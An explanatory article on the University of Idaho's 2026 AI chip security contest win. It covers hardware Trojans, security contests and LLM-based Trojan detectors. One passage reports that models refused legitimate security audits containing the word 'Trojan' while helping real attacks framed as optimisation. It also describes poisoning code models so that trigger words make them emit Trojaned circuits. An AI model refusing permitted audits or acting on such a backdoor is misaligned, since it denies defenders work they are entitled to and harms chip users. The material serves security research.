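# The University of Idaho's 2026 win in a global AI chip security challenge

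## How a chip is designed and where its security can fail

On 16 October 2026, the University of Idaho announced that one of its teams had won a global AI challenge in chip design security. Lloyd Alcorn, an electrical engineering undergraduate, won first place, according to Targeted News Service's copy of the release.

The phrase "AI chip security" in the university's headline can mean using AI to make any chip more secure, including those in cars, routers and power stations. It can also mean securing the chips that run AI, such as the accelerators Nvidia sells to data centres, where one worry is theft of the models running on them. The university describes the contest as "a global AI challenge advancing semiconductor design security and innovation", which fits the first meaning. The two meanings overlap because the designs of AI accelerators also need to be checked. *Sabotage by design*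 (Carleo-Evangelist, 2026) quotes Sanjay Goel, who chairs the University at Albany's department of information security, on the need for companies like Nvidia and Intel to work out how to create trusted designs and test them.

### From code to silicon

Engineers design modern digital chips by writing code rather than drawing each transistor. Software then turns the code into a drawing that a factory can print.

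*OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI layout software on ten chip designs. One is a UART controller, a small circuit that lets a chip send and receive data one bit at a time over a serial line. It has 368 cells, which are ready-made drawings of logic gates or storage elements. The largest design, a version of Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator, has nearly 1.5 million cells.

The UART starts as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in a language called Verilog, which describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. The circuit starts counting when the line drops from 1 to 0, shifts the incoming bit into a register in the middle of each bit period, and raises a flag after eight bits so that the processor can collect the byte. An engineer at the design firm may write this code, but because a UART is a standard part, the firm may well license it from a supplier of ready-made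 blocks or use an open-source version. Anyone who can edit the code can change what the chip does, including the firm's own staff, the supplier, and whoever controls the public repository from which the firm copied the block.

Next, a synthesis program converts the RTL code into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. This removes comments and most variable names, which help a human reader see what a line is for. The design firm seldom writes this program itself. It buys its design tools from vendors such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three that *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) covers. A tampered tool could add gates that correspond to nothing in the RTL code, which is one reason to compare the netlist with the code using a separate program.

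More design tools then produce the layout, the geometric drawing that goes to the factory. Li and colleagues divide this work into five steps. Floorplanning sets the area of the circuit and the positions of its pins along the edge. Power planning adds a grid of supply wires. Placement positions each of the 368 cells. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock signal to the storage elements at nearly the same moment. Routing draws the remaining wires through several layers of metal, following the factory's spacing rules. Because the steps constrain each other, the engineer may have to return to an earlier one, for example when a poor floorplan leaves too little room for the wires.

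Most design firms do not own an advanced factory. They send the layout, typically as a file in the GDS II format, to an outside manufacturer, which makes a set of masks (the stencils for printing each layer) and uses them to make the chips. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, list who could tamper with the design at this stage: the factory itself, a single rogue engineer there, or someone who intercepts the file in transit. In the attack they study, the attacker only replaces one cell with another from the same library, and manufacture then proceeds as normal. For instance, the attacker might replace a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, with an inverter, which flips it.

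Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design was clean when it left the design firm. That assumption presumably does not suit a contest in design security, because a dishonest employee, a doctored block or a subverted tool would compromise the design before that point.

### Mistakes and Trojans

Most flaws in chip designs are mistakes. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) documents one in detail. The three work at Verkor, which builds AI agents for chip design (an agent is a large language model, or LLM, that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human help). Partway through designing a processor, their agent wrote logic that failed to discard the instruction just after a jump. The processor should have skipped that instruction, but it ran it and wrote a value into the wrong register. The agent caught the error by running the same program on a trusted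 simulator and comparing the two register by register. The mismatch appeared within the first few writes.

That flaw was easy to catch because it broke ordinary programs. Security flaws are often harder to catch. For example, a chip whose debug port still gives access to secret keys after it leaves the factory can otherwise work as intended, so it passes tests of its normal functions.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change that someone hides in a chip's design or manufacture. It usually has a trigger, which is the rare condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. In the UART, the trigger might be a particular series of incoming bytes, and the payload might send a secret key from elsewhere in the chip over the same serial line. Until those bytes arrive, the UART behaves as its specification requires. Other payloads shut the chip down, make it wear out early,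 or give an ordinary program the powers of the operating system.

Whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate matters more for finding it than for exploiting it, since an outsider who knows about the flaw can exploit either kind. Designers can make mistakes anywhere, and a broad set of tests has a fair chance of finding them. Someone who plants a Trojan, however, may have read the test plan and can pick a trigger that the tests don't cover. It can also be impossible to tell from the design alone whether a flaw was deliberate. An open debug port, for example, is an oversight or a backdoor depending on who left it open and why, but the RTL code is the same in both cases.

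### Why a patch seldom works

A software company can fix a flaw by sending out new code, but new code can't rearrange the transistors and wires in a chip. To fix a flaw in their arrangement, the chipmaker has to correct the design, pay for new masks, manufacture the chip again, and replace the chips that customers already have.

Leading-edge chips are expensive to develop. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) cite an estimate of more than $30 million for one set of masks in N2, the 2-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and put the full development of a new chip at over $400 million and 18 to 36 months. Their earlier paper notes that verification, checking a design before manufacture, often takes more than half of the total spend. A UART on an old process would cost a tiny fraction of that, but chips already in use would be just as impossible to fix.

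Some chips, called FPGAs, are exceptions because their owners can reconfigure the logic after manufacture. Processor makers can also sometimes ship an update that disables a faulty feature or makes programs avoid it, though this often slows the processor. Such workarounds help much less with a Trojan than with a known mistake, because someone has to find the Trojan first and software has to be able to block its payload.

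### A trigger that random tests miss

Engineers usually look for unanticipated errors by feeding a design random inputs and checking the outputs. This is unlikely to set off a well-chosen trigger, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the chip around the UART has a 32-bit data bus, and a Trojan fires when the bus carries one particular value. A 32-bit signal can take 2³² values, which is 4,294,967,296. If each cycle of a test puts a fresh random value on the bus, the chance of hitting the trigger in any one cycle is 1 in about 4.3 billion. The chance of at least one hit in *n* cycles is

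1 − (1 − 1/2³²)ⁿ

A tester who runs a billion random cycles has about a 21% chance of exposing this Trojan, so the test will usually miss it. A 50% chance takes roughly 3 billion cycles, and a 99% chance takes about 20 billion.

Simulating a design before manufacture is slow, and test runs that are sensible for finding mistakes can be too small to have much chance of setting off a 32-bit trigger. Verkor's agent tested an encryption circuit with about 100,000 random inputs, plus the official test cases. If each random input put one random value on the watched signal, the chance of setting off such a trigger would be about 1 in 43,000. The agent generated 918,000 tests for a floating-point adder, and even if all of them were random, the chance would be about 1 in 4,700.

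A finished chip runs much faster than a simulation. At a billion cycles a second, random values would hit a 32-bit trigger after about four seconds on average, provided the tester can drive that signal at full speed. The attacker can raise the average wait to 585 years by using a 64-bit trigger or requiring two particular 32-bit values in a row, and still needs only one try because they know the value.

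The extra circuitry is small. Comparing 32 bits with a fixed value takes about a dozen four-input gates. A careful reader might notice them among the UART's 368 cells, but they would make up less than one in 100,000 of the accelerator's 1.5 million cells. A test can also set off the trigger and still miss the attack if the payload leaks a key through a channel the tester is not watching.

Because a Trojan's trigger has to be somewhere in the design, investigators can also search the design for it instead of trying random inputs. Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle* gives a harmless example from October 2026. The trading firm had published the layout of a small chip that reveals a hidden message only after receiving the right 121 bits, the solution to a logic puzzle. With about 2.7 × 10³⁶ possible inputs, guessing was hopeless. Solvers instead recovered the netlist from the layout,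 worked out what condition the gates tested, and calculated the answer, many of them using tools written by AI. Their task was easier than hunting for a Trojan because the chip was tiny, Jane Street had left the cell names in the file, and everyone knew there was something to find.

A simulation of a chip can pass the available tests and still be wrong. One entrant, Alejandro Soto Franco, built a simulation that reproduced the sample signals Jane Street had supplied, but it had every cell of one type wrong, which disabled one of the puzzle's rules. Soto Franco found the error only by running a second simulator on additional inputs.

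### What AI adds for designers, attackers and defenders

For designers, agents can now carry a design through every step described above. Verkor's went from a 219-word specification to the layout of a working processor in 12 hours, with performance close to that of a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. Two months later the company reported that a newer version had designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours and fitted it to an FPGA. Verkor chose these examples itself, and success rates over a fixed set of tasks are lower. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) tested six agents in 396 runs from specification to layout, and only 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones met the requirements. The best agent on a benchmark that Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released in October 2026 ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch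 Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Results seem to depend heavily on the tools and instructions around the model. On the tasks of Li and colleagues, one Google model passed 18.9% alone and 84.4% inside their multi-agent system. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which a human set the goals and approved the work while agents wrote and checked the processor's RTL code. If this becomes normal, design firms will produce a lot of code that no engineer has read line by line, which makes automated checking for flaws more valuable.

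LLMs can also help attackers, since a model that can write a UART can write one with a Trojan in it. In *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026) warn that this lets people with little hardware training do what once took an expert. They also describe attackers planting examples in the public code that developers use to train a model. The poisoned model behaves normally until an engineer's request contains a rare word such as "secure" or "robust", and then it writes a circuit with a Trojan inside. Defenders can have an LLM read RTL code and point to suspicious lines, which suits triggers that are visible in the code but that random inputs will almost never activate. Safety training can interfere with such checks. Knechtel and colleagues report tests in which leading models refused legitimate security audits because the request contained the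 word "Trojan", but went along with real attacks presented as routine optimisation. At IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* in May 2026, the organisers asked red teams, the attackers, to hide Trojans in small circuits with the help of LLMs, and blue teams, the defenders, to find them with LLMs and other tools.

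## What is on record about the Idaho win

The claim that Idaho won comes from an article Alexiss Turner wrote for the university's newsroom. Targeted News Service, which republishes press releases, carried a copy with the same date. The copy confirms that the university announced the win, but it isn't independent evidence of the result.

Turner writes in the subheading that Alcorn won at the "world's largest chip design competition". The article opens: "For nearly a month, Lloyd Alcorn did not touch grass." "Touch grass" is internet slang for going outside, so Alcorn presumably spent those weeks at a screen. The contest may have lasted nearly a month, or Alcorn may have spent that long on an entry to a longer one.

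The headline, the subheading and the university's one-line summary don't include the contest's name, organiser or date, or any description of the entry, the prize or an adviser. Turner's full article on the university's website may include these details.

### One student or a team

The university credits a "team" in the headline and one undergraduate in the subheading. Both can be true, since some contests register even solo entries as teams. Alcorn may also have had teammates whom Turner left out of the subheading, or the university may be counting an adviser.

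The University of Idaho promotes the story with a photograph of two men working together at laptops, but the photograph's description names neither of them. The second man could be a teammate, an adviser or someone who agreed to be in the picture.

Whether Alcorn worked alone matters a good deal in judging the win. A student working alone would have had to learn the tools, choose a method and get it working in a month, whereas an experienced researcher on a team might have supplied the method. An organiser's results page would probably show whether Alcorn had teammates. The German technical university TU Darmstadt, for example, listed the winning team's four members, their university and their adviser when it announced the results of a similar contest in *HackTheSilicon @ DATE’25 Award Winners Announced!* (2025).

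### Chip security or chip design

The contest is a "chip security challenge" in the headline and a chip design competition in the subheading. Entrants in a design contest might try to produce a working circuit that is small or fast, while those in a security contest might look for flaws in someone else's circuit or plant new ones.

The security challenge may have been one track of a larger design competition. In that case, "world's largest" could describe the whole event, while Alcorn placed first in one part of it, perhaps against far fewer rivals. Or Turner may have used "chip design" as a plainer phrase for "hardware security", in which case there was only one contest and "world's largest" describes the one Alcorn won.

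The address of the university's web page includes the words "secure microchips using AI", so Alcorn probably used AI as a tool. The phrase could describe a program that finds Trojans or one that plants them, since organisers of attack contests also hope to make chips more secure. It is also unclear whether Alcorn used an LLM, an agent or a smaller model trained for one task.

### Which contest it was

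The contest remains unidentified. Several events in 2026 resemble Turner's description, but a resemblance doesn't show that Alcorn entered any of them.

The closest match to Turner's wording is Hack@DAC, a contest at the Design Automation Conference (DAC), a large annual meeting on chip design tools. DAC advertises it as the "world's largest hardware security competition", which differs from Turner's phrase only in the kind of competition. But TU Darmstadt used the same superlative for HackTheSilicon, which it organised with Texas A&M University and Intel, and the University of Idaho's own profile of one of its engineering professors uses it for a third contest, Hello:CTF. The contest therefore can't be identified from the superlative, and without entry numbers there is no way to tell which contest is the largest.

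DAC 2026 also hosted contests that were explicitly about AI. In Texas A&M SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge*, entrants built agents to attack chip designs. It was part of the GREAT Workshop, which also included a hardware redaction challenge (redaction means withholding a sensitive part of a design so that others can't copy it) and another round of the AHA! Challenge, which IEEE HOST had run in May. In DAC's *GenAI Chip Hackathon*, entrants used generative AI for the steps from RTL code to layout. The red-teaming challenge fits the description "chip security challenge" better, and the hackathon fits "chip design competition" better.

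The Texas A&M lab launched its challenge on 23 May. The finals and the in-person part of the hackathon were both on 26 July, about nine weeks later. Entrants could have spent nearly a month on one stage, though the lab gives conflicting dates for the stages. Finalists had the test environment for either six or twenty days before they had to submit their final code, depending on which set of dates is correct.

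Idaho announced the win 82 days after that. The delay doesn't rule these contests out, because a university might well wait until students are back in the autumn to publicise a summer win. But a contest that ran from early September to early October would better fit both the month of work and the announcement date.

The Idaho win can't have been in IEEE HOST's 2026 hardware hacking competition, because Alcorn isn't on any of the top three teams the conference published. The winning team was Probably Secure, whose members were Parnia Talebi, Marissa Marcarelli and Hasala Senevirathne. The Idaho win could still have been in the AHA! Challenge, a separate contest at the same conference.

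A results list naming Alcorn would identify the contest and independently support the first-place claim. For now, the university is the only source for the win and for the contest's global reach and size. The first-place claim is probably the safest of these, because the organiser and the other entrants would know if it were false. The "world's largest" claim deserves more caution, since organisers use such phrases to promote their contests and a university has little reason to check them.

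### Chip security at Idaho

Idaho has expertise that could have helped an undergraduate enter such a contest. Zain Ul Abideen, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, works on hardware security and AI-assisted chip design. The university's profile lists him as a winner of Hello:CTF in March 2025, possibly before he came to Idaho from Carnegie Mellon University. In June 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research carried an advertisement for two PhD students to join an Idaho research group whose planned topics included hardware Trojans, reverse engineering and the use of LLMs in hardware security (IACR, 2025). Alcorn's department also has links to a microelectronics research centre and a centre for secure and dependable systems (University of Idaho, *Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering*). None of this is evidence that Abideen or either centre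 had a part in Alcorn's entry.

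## How AI chip security contests work and what a win shows

Whichever contest Alcorn won, how much the win shows depends on the task, how much of the work entrants could leave to AI, what the judges rewarded and how strong the other entrants were. Contests with very similar names differ on all of these.

### Attacking a design

CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event that began at New York University in 2003, includes an AI Hardware Attack Challenge. In 2025 the first task was to use AI tools to add Trojans to a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method. According to CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025*, the task had easy, medium and hard versions worth increasing points, and a team could enter all three. Software graded entries on whether they worked. Over the following days, judges checked by hand that teams had followed the rules and gave extra points for things like the "most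 creative use of AI".

The rules of CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack* required teams to complete every challenge with AI tools and to submit full logs, including every conversation with an LLM. CSAW released the first task on 10 July and closed entries in early October, so teams had almost three months for the qualifying stage.

The finalists then moved from a single circuit to OpenTitan, Google's open-source design for a security chip. According to *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025), from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), they had to use generative AI to introduce vulnerabilities and exploit them, and the altered design still had to pass its standard tests. A team from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur, won, and the University of New South Wales came second. Md Omar Faruque of New Mexico State University, who competed alone, shared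 third place with a team of five students from RPI and the University of Texas at Dallas. That team had one more member than CSAW's published limit of four.

For 2026 CSAW tightened its rule on AI. Students may use ordinary software alongside AI, but "no human may write the actual hardware design", according to CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2026*. Teams had two weeks, from 18 September to 2 October, to figure out how the design on an educational circuit board worked and have AI add a Trojan to it. CSAW planned a 24-hour final in New York with the physical boards. This is unlikely to be the contest Alcorn won, though the dates are close to Idaho's announcement, because only teams from the US and Canada could enter and the early October stage produced finalists rather than a winner.

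The organisers have wanted AI to do most of the work for some time. *CSAW Competition*, an entrant's copy of the rules from an earlier round, includes the line "the more that the LLM did, the better". Judges in that round also scored how severe the vulnerability was, how well it was hidden, and whether the team could demonstrate its effect.

A study in *IEEE Security & Privacy* used data from two years of the contest. NYU's engineering school, Tandon, reported that the researchers concluded LLMs could help both novices and experts create Trojans. Brooklyn Eagle's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* (2025) adds that the resulting vulnerabilities rated "medium to high severity", and quotes the lead author, Jason Blocklove, who also organises the contest: "AI tools definitely simplify the process of adding these vulnerabilities." The entries show that student teams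 can plant serious flaws with AI. They are weaker evidence of how much the AI helped, because the contest gives points for leaving the work to an LLM and so has no comparison group doing the same job without one.

In the Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming Challenge, held at the GREAT Workshop in July 2026, the entrants' agents had to carry out the attack themselves. Texas A&M SETH Lab opened the contest to academics and industry engineers. The agents had to find security flaws, insert Trojans, and defeat obfuscation, which disguises a netlist to hide what it does. Teams qualified with a two-page abstract. Finalists then submitted their code, their results on targets the organisers supplied, and a live dashboard of the agent's reasoning, tool use and successes.

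The lab graded entries on five criteria, but didn't publish their weights: how reliably the attacks succeed, how little human help the agent needs, how well it handles different designs and kinds of attack, the quality of the dashboard, and innovation. The dashboard and innovation have little to do with how dangerous the agent is, so a team could win with a slightly weaker agent and a better presentation. The lab's contest page doesn't list the winners or the number of entrants.

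### Finding what someone else planted

In the AHA! Challenge at IEEE HOST in May 2026, the same teams attacked and then defended. They had a week in April to get an AI system to insert Trojans into a design. After a week's break, they had another week to find the other teams' Trojans and propose repairs. Students could paste the AI's code into the design but not alter it, and they had to do all detection through a generative AI tool. Each team had an adviser and up to four students, and handed in logs of everything, including messages between agents. Judges looked at the AI system as well as the Trojans it made.

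IEEE HOST's *HOST 2026 Awards* has no separate AHA! entry, but the conference describes AHA! as a "Hardware Hacking Competition". The hardware hacking prizes, which went to Probably Secure, Byte by Byte and ASEEC Lab, are therefore almost certainly the AHA! results. If so, Alcorn can't have won the May round of AHA! either.

The defenders in AHA! had a large advantage over anyone checking a real chip. They knew that every design they received contained a Trojan, and they had worked on the clean version two weeks earlier. The published guidelines don't forbid comparing the two versions.

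LAST-X, a workshop at the NDSS security conference, planned a much shorter test for 2026. Teams of two or three students get four hours, a commercial LLM of their choice and a design tool to find Trojans in increasingly difficult netlists. According to NDSS's *Call for Competition Challenges*, the team that correctly detects the most Trojans wins. The organisers log every exchange with the LLM. Trojans are harder to find in a netlist than in RTL code, where names and comments help. But every circuit contains at least one Trojan, so the contest can't measure the false alarm rate, the share of clean designs that a method wrongly flags. The call mentions no penalty for wrong guesses and gives no results.

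The GREAT Workshop's Hardware IP Redaction Challenge was also about defence, but against copying. Texas A&M's SETH Lab lists it alongside the red-teaming challenge but gives no rules or winners for it.

Hack@DAC, part of the HackTheSilicon series, has a longer record. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which some of the organisers co-wrote, explains the format. The organisers plant flaws in a large open-source chip design, modelling them on real ones with advice from industry. Teams may use any tool, AI or not. For each flaw, they submit a report that gives its location, explains its effect on security, rates its severity and demonstrates an exploit. Experts from industry and universities judge the reports.

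According to the University of Florida's *First Place Win in HACK@DAC Competition*, the live phase of HACK@DAC 2025 took place on 22–25 June, after an earlier phase, and teams had to propose a fix for each flaw they found. Four PhD students from Florida and George Mason University won as Gatriots. George Mason University's *Hack yeah* reports that eight teams competed and that the winners worked for almost 48 hours straight. A team from UC Davis came third with a partly automated AI system for finding and confirming flaws.

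Any Hack@DAC team can download the original OpenTitan code, compare it with the contest version and see which lines the organisers changed. The written report used to guard against this shortcut, because a team that had only compared the two versions would struggle to explain a flaw and exploit it. An LLM can now write a convincing report from the same comparison.

To test how well this shortcut works, Rostami and colleagues ran four LLM-based detectors on 50 planted flaws from three 2025 HackTheSilicon contests. They ran each detector with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. One detector received only the differences between the original and altered code and found 83.3% of the flaws. The other three received the altered code plus related material that software had retrieved from the original project, and found between 75.0% and 77.1%.

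The researchers then had an LLM rewrite the code so that it looked different but did the same thing, and used a separate program to prove that the two versions were equivalent. On fully rewritten code, the first detector found 54.3% of the flaws, and the share of its reports that were correct fell from 67.2% to 15.5%. For the most elaborate of the other three detectors, that share fell to 15.3%.

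Rostami and colleagues conclude that the detectors had been comparing code rather than reasoning about security. It is hard to be so sure from this experiment, because the rewriting also scattered the clues to each flaw and added harmless changes, which would hamper genuine analysis too. A detector that sees only differences is bound to do worse once most of them are harmless. The detectors also still found about half the flaws. But the results do show that a high score on public code can depend heavily on having the original for comparison, which an engineer checking a new commercial design doesn't have.

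### Designing a chip with AI

Some design contests do not involve security. The GenAI Chip Hackathon, for example, has ordinary design and verification tasks. DAC runs it with ICLAD, a conference on designing chips with LLMs, and split the 2026 event into two tracks with separate prizes. In one, teams used small models that run on a laptop. In the other, they could use large cloud models, and they had an online phase from 25 May to 25 June before the final on 26 July. DAC offered up to ten of the cloud teams a presentation slot based on their online results, but the others could still compete in person.

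DAC's page for the 2026 hackathon lists no results. In 2025, three Texas A&M graduate students, Kevin Tieu, Fenghua Wu and Runzhi Wang, won the large-model track, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Chip, chip, hooray! Texas A&M team wins AI chip design challenge* (2025). A UC Davis team won the small-model track by using lightweight models to help verify RTL code within strict time limits.

The AI Hardware Design League, which the University of Arizona runs, combines design with security. Teams started work on a secure processor in October 2025, and the organisers awarded the prizes on 12 May 2026. San Francisco State University won best overall design and the graduate division, as University of Arizona's *AI Hardware Design League doubles in size* reports. Ankara Yıldırım Beyazıt University won the prize for most secure design, and Hanoi University of Science and Technology won the undergraduate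 and community college division. No Idaho team is among the winners.

The overall winner may not have built a processor. San Francisco State University's *SFSU Student Team Earns Top Honors at AI-HDL* describes an AES encryption engine that the team took from RTL code to a finished layout. Encryption engines often sit beside a processor, so it may have been one part of a larger entry. The best overall design and the most secure design came from different teams, so first place in a secure chip contest doesn't necessarily mean the best security.

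### Testing "world's largest"

Two of the competing claims to be the largest hardware security competition, those of DAC and TU Darmstadt, refer to the same contest, since Hack@DAC is the HackTheSilicon event held at DAC. UC Davis calls it the largest "cybersecurity hardware capture the flag competition", a narrower category limited to contests in which teams score by finding or exploiting weaknesses that the organisers have prepared. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *CSAW ’25 Adding AI, Subtracting Emerging Threats, Multiplying Cyber Protections* (2026) calls CSAW the "world's largest student-run cybersecurity event" on one page and the "most comprehensive" on another.

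Whether a contest is the largest depends on the category it is compared within. Turner's category, "chip design competition", is broad and includes China's national student contest in integrated circuits, which drew more than 8,800 teams from over 570 universities and colleges in 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *兰大团队首获全国大学生集成电路创新创业大赛一等奖*, a newspaper report on a prize for Lanzhou University. Companies set the contest's 34 tasks, and 300 teams reached the final. A contest built around a single open-source processor project can also attract many teams. *OPF Announces Winners of Microwatt CPU Hackathon* (OpenPOWER Foundation, 2025) reports more than 300 registered teams.

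| Contest | What the figure covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| China's national student contest | 2026, first round | over 8,800 teams; over 25,000 students and teachers |
| CSAW | 2025, all 12 challenges | over 3,000 participants |
| HackTheSilicon | 15 contests since 2018 | over 1,600 participants |
| Microwatt hackathon | 2025, registrations | over 300 teams |
| AI Hardware Design League | 2025–26 | 108 teams; 604 students |
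| Hack@DAC | 2025 | 8 teams |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Some people who register never submit anything, and the eight teams at Hack@DAC may be only those who reached the live phase. HackTheSilicon's total averages a little over 100 participants per contest. But differences in counting can't explain the gap at the top. If the phrase in Idaho's subheading is literally true, Alcorn's contest had more than 8,800 teams, about 80 times as many as the AI Hardware Design League. Turner or the organiser more likely meant a narrower category, such as hardware security, or left out national contests.

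Universities can be careless with such numbers even when they have the right ones. Arizona's headline says its league doubled in size and the article says participation nearly tripled, but by the article's own figures it grew from 172 students to 604, about three and a half times as many.

### What a first place is evidence of

The win shows that the judges thought the Gatriots' method of finding flaws in OpenTitan worked better over about two days than the methods of seven other teams. This is evidence of skill, since the flaws were hard to find and the teams had to demonstrate exploits. But if all eight teams were equally good, each would still have a one in eight chance of winning. The three contests that Rostami and colleagues studied had 50 flaws in total, or about 17 each, so one or two lucky finds could plausibly change the rankings.

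A second good result makes luck a less likely explanation. The Gatriots came second at another HackTheSilicon event that September. Kevin Immanuel Gubbi led both of the UC Davis teams that placed at DAC in 2025, and was on the ASEEC Lab team that came third at HOST in 2026. Alcorn has no comparable second result on record so far.

What a win shows depends as much on who the rivals are as on how many there are. Many of the teams that place in these contests consist of PhD students from hardware security labs, so it would be unusual for an undergraduate to beat them. The AI Hardware Design League, however, has a separate division for undergraduates. It also awards six top prizes each year, including those for security, energy use and area, so five different teams could claim a first place in 2026.

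The field is also small, with ties between organisers and entrants. Blocklove leads the organising of both CSAW's attack challenge and AHA!. Kanad Basu, who mentored the RPI and Dallas team at CSAW, co-chairs the hardware hacking competition at HOST. A team from the host university won the first AI Hardware Design League, according to University of Arizona's *ECE team wins first place in the inaugural AI-Hardware Design League* (2025). These ties make it useful to know who judged and who else entered, though they don't mean that the judging was unfair.

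No contest described here can show how well the winning method would work on a chipmaker's own designs. Entrants know that the code contains flaws, they can often compare it with a public original, and they are seldom penalised much for false alarms. An attacker's win is similarly limited, because it is easier to get a Trojan past the organisers' tests than past a company's whole verification process.

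The organisers say researchers have few better options. Commercial designs are secret, so academics rarely get to test their tools on them. Rostami and colleagues argue that a large open-source chip, with flaws modelled on industry's own, is a realistic substitute and provides a public test set that others can use. Raghul Saravanan of the Gatriots similarly defends the time limit, arguing that a real defender also has to find as many bugs as possible quickly. These are good reasons to hold the contests and to take a win more seriously than a result on a toy circuit. But a ranking doesn't measure how many flaws a method would miss on a chip whose flaws weren't planted for a contest.

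Credit is also hard to divide between the winner and the model. The logs that CSAW and HOST require would help, but a results list doesn't include them. RPI's account of its third-place team suggests that the students supplied most of the judgement. They read the documentation and code, decided where a weakness was likely and assessed how serious it would be. LLMs drafted tests and small pieces of code, which the students checked by hand before running simulations. In the red-teaming challenge, the agent ran the attack alone, so the human contribution was designing the agent.

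Designing the system around a model can be a substantial contribution. For example, the Google model did much better inside Li and colleagues' multi-agent system. In CSAW's 2025 Embedded Security Challenge, students used LLMs to attack a small circuit board, and the organisers attributed success to how precisely the teams directed the models. But a team can also gain an edge by choosing a better model or paying for more of its time, and a first place alone doesn't show where the team's advantage came from.

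A baseline would help separate the two. In CSAW's Cyber Reasoning Challenge, a software contest, the organisers give every team a starter kit of two working systems built on Codex and Claude Code, and teams can replace or extend the parts. The difference between a team's score and the kit's score is a fair measure of what the team added. The published rules of the chip contests above don't describe such a kit.

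Much of the organisers' case for these contests doesn't depend on the ranking. NORDTECH (2024), a sponsor of CSAW's attack challenge, presents it as workforce development. Soheil Salehi, who founded the AI Hardware Design League, wants to open chip design to students of any background, anywhere in the world, and points to teams from Vietnam, Nigeria and Türkiye. A student on a losing team can learn as much as one on the winning team, but it is less clear how much either learns when the rules reward leaving the work to an LLM. Rostami and colleagues worry about this in their own contests, and they want future entrants to work on rewritten code so that comparing files no longer helps.

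## Experiments on AI that finds or plants hardware Trojans

Researchers who build Trojan detectors can measure how many Trojans a method misses and how many clean designs it wrongly flags. Contest organisers rank entrants but seldom measure either. Both numbers matter because a program that flags every design as infected misses no Trojans but is useless for telling infected designs from clean ones.

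### How an LLM-based detector works

RTL code and netlists are text, so an LLM can process them directly. In the simplest setup, an engineer pastes a block of code into a prompt and asks a general-purpose model whether the code contains a Trojan. The model returns an answer and an explanation.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Missouri published PEARL, which uses AI models to look for hardware Trojans in chip designs. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, they gave each model no examples, one example or a few examples before asking it about a new circuit. PEARL doesn't need a clean copy of the design for comparison.

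Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) gave the models more information in *TrojanWhisper*. (Lead author Md Omar Faruque later shared third place in CSAW's 2025 final.) First, an LLM compared clean and infected circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of example Trojans, and listed warning signs, such as a suspicious counter or a comparison with a value that should almost never occur. Software then ranked these signs by how well they worked on other circuits. For each new circuit, the model used the signs to report the number of Trojans, the lines that formed each trigger and payload, and the kind of harm. GPT-4o took about six seconds and cost less than a cent per circuit.

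In a UART, for instance, the model might flag a line that compares each incoming byte with a fixed value, because an ordinary serial link rarely needs such a comparison.

A model can correctly report that a circuit contains a Trojan and still be wrong about which lines form its trigger or payload. On 14 infected circuits, 98% of the lines that GPT-4o labelled as part of a trigger were correctly labelled, but only 32% of the lines it labelled as payload were.

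*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to turn circuit code into numbers and separate classifiers to detect Trojans, rather than asking the LLM for a verdict. The LLM is fine-tuned on Verilog, meaning that its developers trained it further on a large amount of Verilog code. It converts each piece of a circuit's text into a long list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning in context. The researchers average these lists over the whole circuit, compress the result to 128 numbers and pass it to a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell clean circuits from infected ones. Another classifier evaluates each line together with its neighbours. The method reports whether the circuit is infected, the type of Trojan and a ranking of suspicious lines, but gives no written reasons. An engineer can start at the top of the ranking, since the real Trojan lines were consistently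 in the top 3–5%.

*BERT-HIT*, by Zhang, Tehrani and colleagues from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Adeia, applies a similar idea to netlists. It trains BERT, an older kind of language model that classifies text and doesn't write answers, to recognise Trojans from the way a netlist describes its gates and connections. The model highlights the parts of the netlist that contributed most to its classification, but doesn't explain the result in words.

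### Simulation, proof and circuit features

Random simulation will almost never set off a well-chosen trigger, but an LLM can read the trigger without running it. However, a failed simulation test is hard to dispute, while someone still has to check anything an LLM flags.

Formal proof is stricter than either. An engineer states a property, for example that a secret key never reaches the serial line, and a program checks mathematically whether any possible input can violate it. But the number of states to check grows very quickly with the size of the design, and the proof covers only the properties someone thought to write down.

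Researchers at North Dakota State University (NDSU) and Southern Illinois University Edwardsville studied a type of clockless circuit that engineers use in spacecraft, cars and military systems. They designed three Trojans that stay dormant on every legal input and leak data only after an abnormal one. Standard checks missed them. Without using an LLM, the team then wrote proofs that also covered illegal inputs, and these found every Trojan in 28 designs, including encryption circuits of up to 2,048 bits (NDSU, 2026). The researchers knew exactly which Trojans they were looking for, so the result is strong evidence that the method catches those three but little evidence that it would catch others. The team still plans to extend the method to more complex circuits whose output depends on past inputs.

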